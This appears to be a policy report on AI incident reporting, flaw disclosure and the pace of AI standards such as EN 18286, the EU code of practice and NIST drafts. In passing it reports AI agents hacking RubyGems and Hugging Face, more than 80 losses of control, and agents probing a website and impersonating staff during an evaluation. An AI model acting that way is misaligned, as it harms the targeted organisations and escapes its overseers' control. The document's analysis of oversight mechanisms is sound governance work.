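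Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, set out seven choices for anyone designing such a system:

- its policy goal
- who submits and who receives reports
- which types of incident count
- whether harm must already have happened
- how to enforce reporting
- whether reporters can stay anonymous
- what happens after a report

The layout of the form isn't on their list, and it isn't among GovAI's recommendations either.

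Still, the lack of a common format caused some problems in 2026. California's complaint counts more than 80 losses of control, while Axios counts tens of thousands of episodes. Nobody can say how these figures relate, because no agreed rule defines a single incident. An attack by 700 agents on one company could count as one incident or 700, and if the same agents then enter four other services, it could count as five. CVE's staff spent a year and a half on similar rules for counting software flaws. Until AI incidents have such rules, readers won't be able to tell whether a company reports more incidents because it is more dangerous or because it is more honest.

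### A form for people outside the company

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form that outside researchers and users could use to report flaws in AI systems, whether or not those flaws have caused harm yet. The form would ask for details such as the system and its version, when and how the flaw appeared, how to reproduce it and which policy it seems to break, with further fields if harm has already occurred. The paper also calls on developers to accept such reports on a wide range of problems and to promise not to sue people who look for flaws in good faith.

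The other part of the proposal is a coordination centre. Suppose a researcher finds a phrasing that gets past the safeguards on Company A's model. The same phrasing may well work on four other companies' models, but the researcher would have to find the right contact at each one and might break some of their terms of use by testing it. With a centre, the researcher would send one report. The centre would pass it to all five companies and agree a publication date that gives them time to fix the flaw before attackers read about it.

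Such a centre might have helped before July, when several victims each knew part of what was happening. Cable and colleagues date the hack of RubyGems, a site for sharing software, from 5 May and the activity on a wiki from 24 May, and agents were probing Hugging Face in the same period. If all three had reported what they saw to one place in a common format, somebody could have noticed the resemblance weeks before the main attack. This kind of detection doesn't require the developer to notice an event or judge it serious.

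But the victims would have had to realize that the intruders were AI agents, which was far from obvious in May. The centre would also have needed staff who were looking for a pattern. Even then, sending a report to a developer doesn't make the developer act. Medical journals could refuse to publish a trial without a registration number, but an AI developer that ignores a flaw report loses nothing unless a customer or regulator penalizes it.

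### What the voluntary accounts changed

Companies might reply that they are already learning from incidents without reporting rules or registries. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argued early on that reporting would build a habit of admitting mistakes and sharing lessons. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute all published accounts of incidents that no law clearly required them to publish.

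The AI Security Institute (AISI) improved its containment and monitoring, told GitHub and other affected parties about the incident, and planned an outside review by METR. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July, apologized to Australia for its slow notice, and called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). These steps go well beyond filling in a form. They count as changes in practice in the terms used for adoption, and they came faster than any legislature could have acted.

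It's harder to say that publishing the accounts caused the changes, because a company whose agents have just hacked another company has good reason to fix its containment even if it publishes nothing. Several disclosures also weren't very voluntary. Hugging Face told OpenAI about the attack, and a newspaper's questions prompted Google's announcement. OpenAI was less open when a state asked for information than when it chose what to disclose. California's complaint says OpenAI answered the subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

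Voluntary accounts are most useful if other people learn from them. Irregular, which runs security tests on AI models, describes an example in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It had made up a company name for a simulated attack, and the name turned out to match a real web address. In a handful of runs, models targeted the real site. Internet standards reserve a few names, such as example.com, for this kind of use, so one line in a shared registry could have spared other testers the same mistake.

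Some evidence suggests that lessons were spreading too slowly. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October in which agents probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated staff during an outside evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. The agents reached no private data. By then the Hugging Face breach had been front-page news for almost three months, and anyone running agents with internet access had been warned. The three events suggest that reading about someone else's accident isn't enough to prevent another. They don't show that the new precautions elsewhere failed, since the organizations that took them may not have run this evaluation.

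Nobody can yet tell whether the rate of incidents is falling, because companies don't publish how many tests they run. Eighty losses of control would be alarming in a thousand tests, but much less so in ten million. A useful incident format would therefore need a field for the number of comparable test runs, which companies would have to fill in even for months without incidents.

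## How long official AI standards took, layer by layer

If formats are easier to agree on than methods, official bodies should finish format standards sooner. European committees have been working on standards for the EU's AI Act since 2021, and by October 2026 only one, EN 18286, had the legal status the Act gives to approved standards. It is a process standard, not a format or a test method.

### Forty-one months to the first harmonised standard

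The AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to manage risks, keep logs and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, among other duties. It leaves most of the technical detail to *harmonised standards*, which are European standards that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. The law presumes that a company following such a standard meets the corresponding requirement, so the authorities have to prove otherwise, according to the Commission.

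CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, formed a joint committee on AI in June 2021. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards in ten areas, including logging, risk management, accuracy, robustness and quality management. The standards were first due in April 2025, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records that the two bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August.

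Smith, a standards expert, blames the delay on the complexity of the work, the number of people who had to agree, and requests for standards in areas with no established practice to write down. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries. Many of them were new to drafting standards, according to slides presented to the Council of the EU. Only one of these explanations, the lack of established practice, is about immature methods. Smith also mentions that the revision of a European cement standard has been under way for over a decade, although engineers have been testing cement for much longer than anyone has been testing AI.

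In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the development of standards, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active on the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. National standards bodies normally vote on a draft twice, first in a public enquiry and then in a formal vote. Under the new measures, if a draft passed the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next edition.

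Several project leaders objected that handing drafts to selected experts broke the bodies' own rules, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). The fast-tracked drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where consensus was proving particularly difficult, according to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). CEN and CENELEC pointed out that the working groups would still see every draft and that the enquiry would remain open. The committee's chair also wrote an implementation plan to address the experts' concerns, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

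The quality management draft showed the risk of the shortcut. Its working group approved the text unanimously on 14 October 2025, but the national bodies then rejected it because too few countries voted in favour and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The enquiry drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). If the draft had narrowly passed, CEN and CENELEC could have published it with those comments unresolved, and companies would have built their procedures on a text that the committee was already rewriting.

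Instead the committee went through the comments, and the formal vote on the draft closed on 11 June 2026 (iTeh Standards, *Artificial intelligence*). The standard was approved that month (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026) and was out by the end of July (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission's decision citing it took effect (Digital Policy Alert). That was 41 months after the request and 18 months after the original deadline.

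### A management system without a test

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants might use the standard to decide who approves a new version, when staff test it and what they do if a customer reports a fault. Other standards in the series are meant to cover how to measure the software's accuracy, but none of them was finished as of October 2026.

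The committee completed a draft standard on risk management in December 2025. DIN, Germany's standards body, now marks its June 2026 German edition of that draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), as withdrawn. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) still listed the European standard as under development in July.

In February, one draft standard covered both accuracy and robustness. By July, its number was being used for a standard on transparency, and the main projects on the Luxembourg list included no general standard on accuracy or robustness. Narrower drafts remained on how to evaluate computer vision and language-processing systems. Methods for showing whether a high-risk system works well enough therefore seem to be among the furthest behind.

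Quality management probably came first because a standard for it could be written without settling those questions. Management standards are also familiar to companies and auditors. ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI, had existed since 2023, although the Commission thought its goals and definitions didn't match the law.

Official formats weren't especially quick either. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging events in AI systems, includes an information model, which is roughly a format for log entries. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, notes that 24970 had already reached consensus, but the quality management draft overtook it because the 24970 ballot was still a few weeks away. In July 2026 it was still unfinished, as was ISO/IEC 25870, a list of data elements for reporting AI incidents that is almost purely a format. By then ISO had published a specification for treating bias,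 in 2024, and a taxonomy of information about AI systems, in 2025. In this small sample, formats were not clearly faster than methods.

### The law's dates moved

The missing standards helped delay the law. The Commission first proposed that the high-risk rules should start only when standards were available, according to ETUC. That would have given a company that wanted more time and had employees on the committee a reason to work slowly. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. The rules for systems used in areas such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

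The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), gives the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The other reason was that national governments were slow to set up supervisory arrangements, so the original dates might have slipped even with better standards work.

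The postponement covered record-keeping as well as accuracy, although a developer can keep a log without knowing how accurate its system should be. EN 18286 was ready more than a year before any company had to have the quality management system it describes. Because one law bundled the layers, the slowest could delay the others, much as happened in the full OSI program for computer networks.

### Nine months for a code and a form

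For general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, the EU relies on a voluntary code of practice. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested any harmonised standards for these models. Independent experts began drafting the code with about a thousand participants on 30 September 2024. They published the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after their deadline but three weeks before the legal duties began.

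Work with many participants therefore doesn't always take several years. The experts chairing it could read everyone's comments and then decide on the wording themselves, without needing national bodies to vote on it.

The code includes a Model Documentation Form with fields for the model's size and design, its licence, its training data, and the computing power and energy used. Each field indicates who may receive the information: the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies building products on the model. The code is much less specific about safety tests. It mentions several kinds, including question sets, attacks by human testers and uplift studies, but developers choose their own tests, which must be rigorous and suit the risk.

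This is better evidence for the "formats first" view than the dates of the European standards, because one drafting process dealt with both layers under one deadline. The drafters could agree on individual fields for describing a model, but only on general criteria for testing it. However, the form has no fields for the results of dangerous-capability tests. Developers of the most powerful models describe those results to the AI Office in a separate, much more loosely structured report. The drafters had settled the easier part of the format, but not the part needed to compare Company A's 64 with Company B's 41.

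The code also contains process rules, including a commitment that requires developers to assign four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Quick drafting left some of the work for later. Fifteen months after the code, DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which examines how developers should interpret this commitment and gives them a checklist.

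About two dozen companies had signed by early August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta refused. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it accepted the open-ended duties on testing but not the chapter containing the form. A format that is simple to write can still be unwelcome, especially if it comes with rules that a company dislikes.

Signing is adoption in the weakest of the three senses. Companies don't have to publish their completed forms, so outsiders can't count them or check the answers. The code also protects signatories less than a harmonised standard would, because it carries no presumption of compliance.

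### NIST's zero drafts

In the United States, NIST has tried to shorten the early stages of formal standardization through its "zero drafts" project, announced in March 2025. A zero draft is a nearly complete proposal that NIST writes with public input and then hands to a standards body, whose members would otherwise have to write the first draft themselves.

NIST offered four subjects and chose testing and the documentation of models and datasets, according to slides by Dunietz. The two it left for later were ways to reduce the risks of AI-generated content, and a common vocabulary for the parts of AI systems. NIST wanted subjects with a "science-backed body of work". It says it chose based on public input and adjusted the scopes to avoid overlap with existing projects.

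The testing document had a detailed outline by July 2025. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) for documentation followed in September. A year after the testing outline, documentation had a full public draft, while testing still had only the outline. The finished testing document will offer a general framework rather than focus on specific methods.

The draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides one template for datasets and one for models. It sets a few requirements and lets particular groups add fields through "profiles". NIST took comments until 16 September 2026. After revising the draft, NIST will send it to the American committee that works with ISO on AI. If that committee proposes it and ISO accepts, it will go through the usual consensus process, with NIST as one of many participants. It could still be years from becoming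 an international standard.

The draft moved faster partly because it avoids the harder questions by covering only models. It leaves out whole AI systems because NIST considers documentation practices for them less mature. A filter that checks a model's answers is part of the system, so a format limited to the model could easily leave out a setting like the one that may have lowered Company B's score.

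NIST's two drafts come closest to a fair comparison of speed between layers, because one agency announced them together and had to consult the public on both. The documentation draft is further along. But NIST's separate draft guidance on running automated tests, AI 800-2, came out in January 2026, six months before the documentation draft. That guidance covers a narrow and fairly settled kind of testing, so drafting speed may depend more on how much a document covers than on whether it is about formats or methods.

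### The dates side by side

In the table, a text is usable if an organization could try to follow it, even as a draft. For small projects, the launch date is often the only one available.

| Layer | Text | Start | First usable text | Binding force | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | EN 18286 | Request, May 2023 | July 2026 | Voluntary; presumption of compliance since October 2026 | On sale; no public count of users |
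| Process and method | European standard on AI risk management | Request, May 2023 | Draft, June 2026 | None yet | None |
| Method | European standards on accuracy and robustness | Request, May 2023 | No final text by October 2026 | None yet | None |
| Method | Government testers' guidance on automated tests | First joint exercise, 2024 | July 2026 | None | No public count of users |
| Method | NIST's zero draft on testing | March 2025 | Outline only, as of July 2026 | None | None |
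| Format | NIST's zero draft on documentation | March 2025 | Draft, July 2026 | None | None |
| Format | EU Model Documentation Form | September 2024 | July 2025 | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty | About two dozen early signatories to the code; completed forms not public |
| Format | STREAM | Launch only | 2025 | None | Reviewers compared three companies' reports with it |
| Format | Every Eval Ever | Launch only | February 2026 | None | About 230,000 results by May 2026, many of them converted from older records |
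| Registry | AI Incident Database | 2018 | November 2020 | None | Public entries, which research groups classify |

The EU's documentation form took a little over nine months to publish, while EN 18286, a process standard, took 38. This roughly fourfold difference may overstate how much faster formats are than process standards, because the chairs of the group that wrote the form had the final say over its wording, while EN 18286 had to pass votes by national bodies. ISO's logging and incident formats have also progressed slowly, which suggests that the gap might have been much smaller if the same committee had written both documents.

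Small teams also look faster because their work becomes visible later. A standards committee's work is timed from a public request, but a research group may discuss a schema for a year before anyone outside hears about it. Small teams do still have an easier job. If two researchers disagree about a field, they can make it optional that afternoon, while a European committee may have to discuss the change with hundreds of people and then persuade enough countries to vote for it. But small teams aren't always quick. The AI Incident Database took about two years to open to the public.

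Legal effect slows standard-setting further because it gives people more reason to argue over what a standard says. Suppose a voluntary guide recommends that hiring software should wrongly reject no more than 5% of qualified applicants. A company whose software rejects 6% can ignore the guide. If the 5% limit is in a harmonised standard, the company loses its easiest way to show that it complies with the law, so it has a strong reason to send someone to the committee to argue for 6%. Groups representing job applicants have just as much reason to argue for 4%.

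These are partly political choices, which is why the committee's procedures have become controversial. A complaint to the European Ombudsman argued that CEN and CENELEC were making discretionary decisions about safety and fundamental rights, while the public couldn't see who sat on the committee or read its minutes. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). More openness could make the standards more legitimate, but it probably won't speed up their development.

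A reporting format might cause the same arguments if it had the same legal effect. Companies can tolerate a voluntary field for the number of times they lost control of an agent, since they can leave it blank. If a high number could lead to a fine, they would examine every word of the field's definition.

Publication dates also don't show how soon anyone uses a standard. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced a British edition of EN 18286 in July 2026, but that only means companies can buy it, and they have little legal reason to use it before December 2027. Every Eval Ever's fast start doesn't show that AI companies use it much, because its developers converted many of the results themselves.
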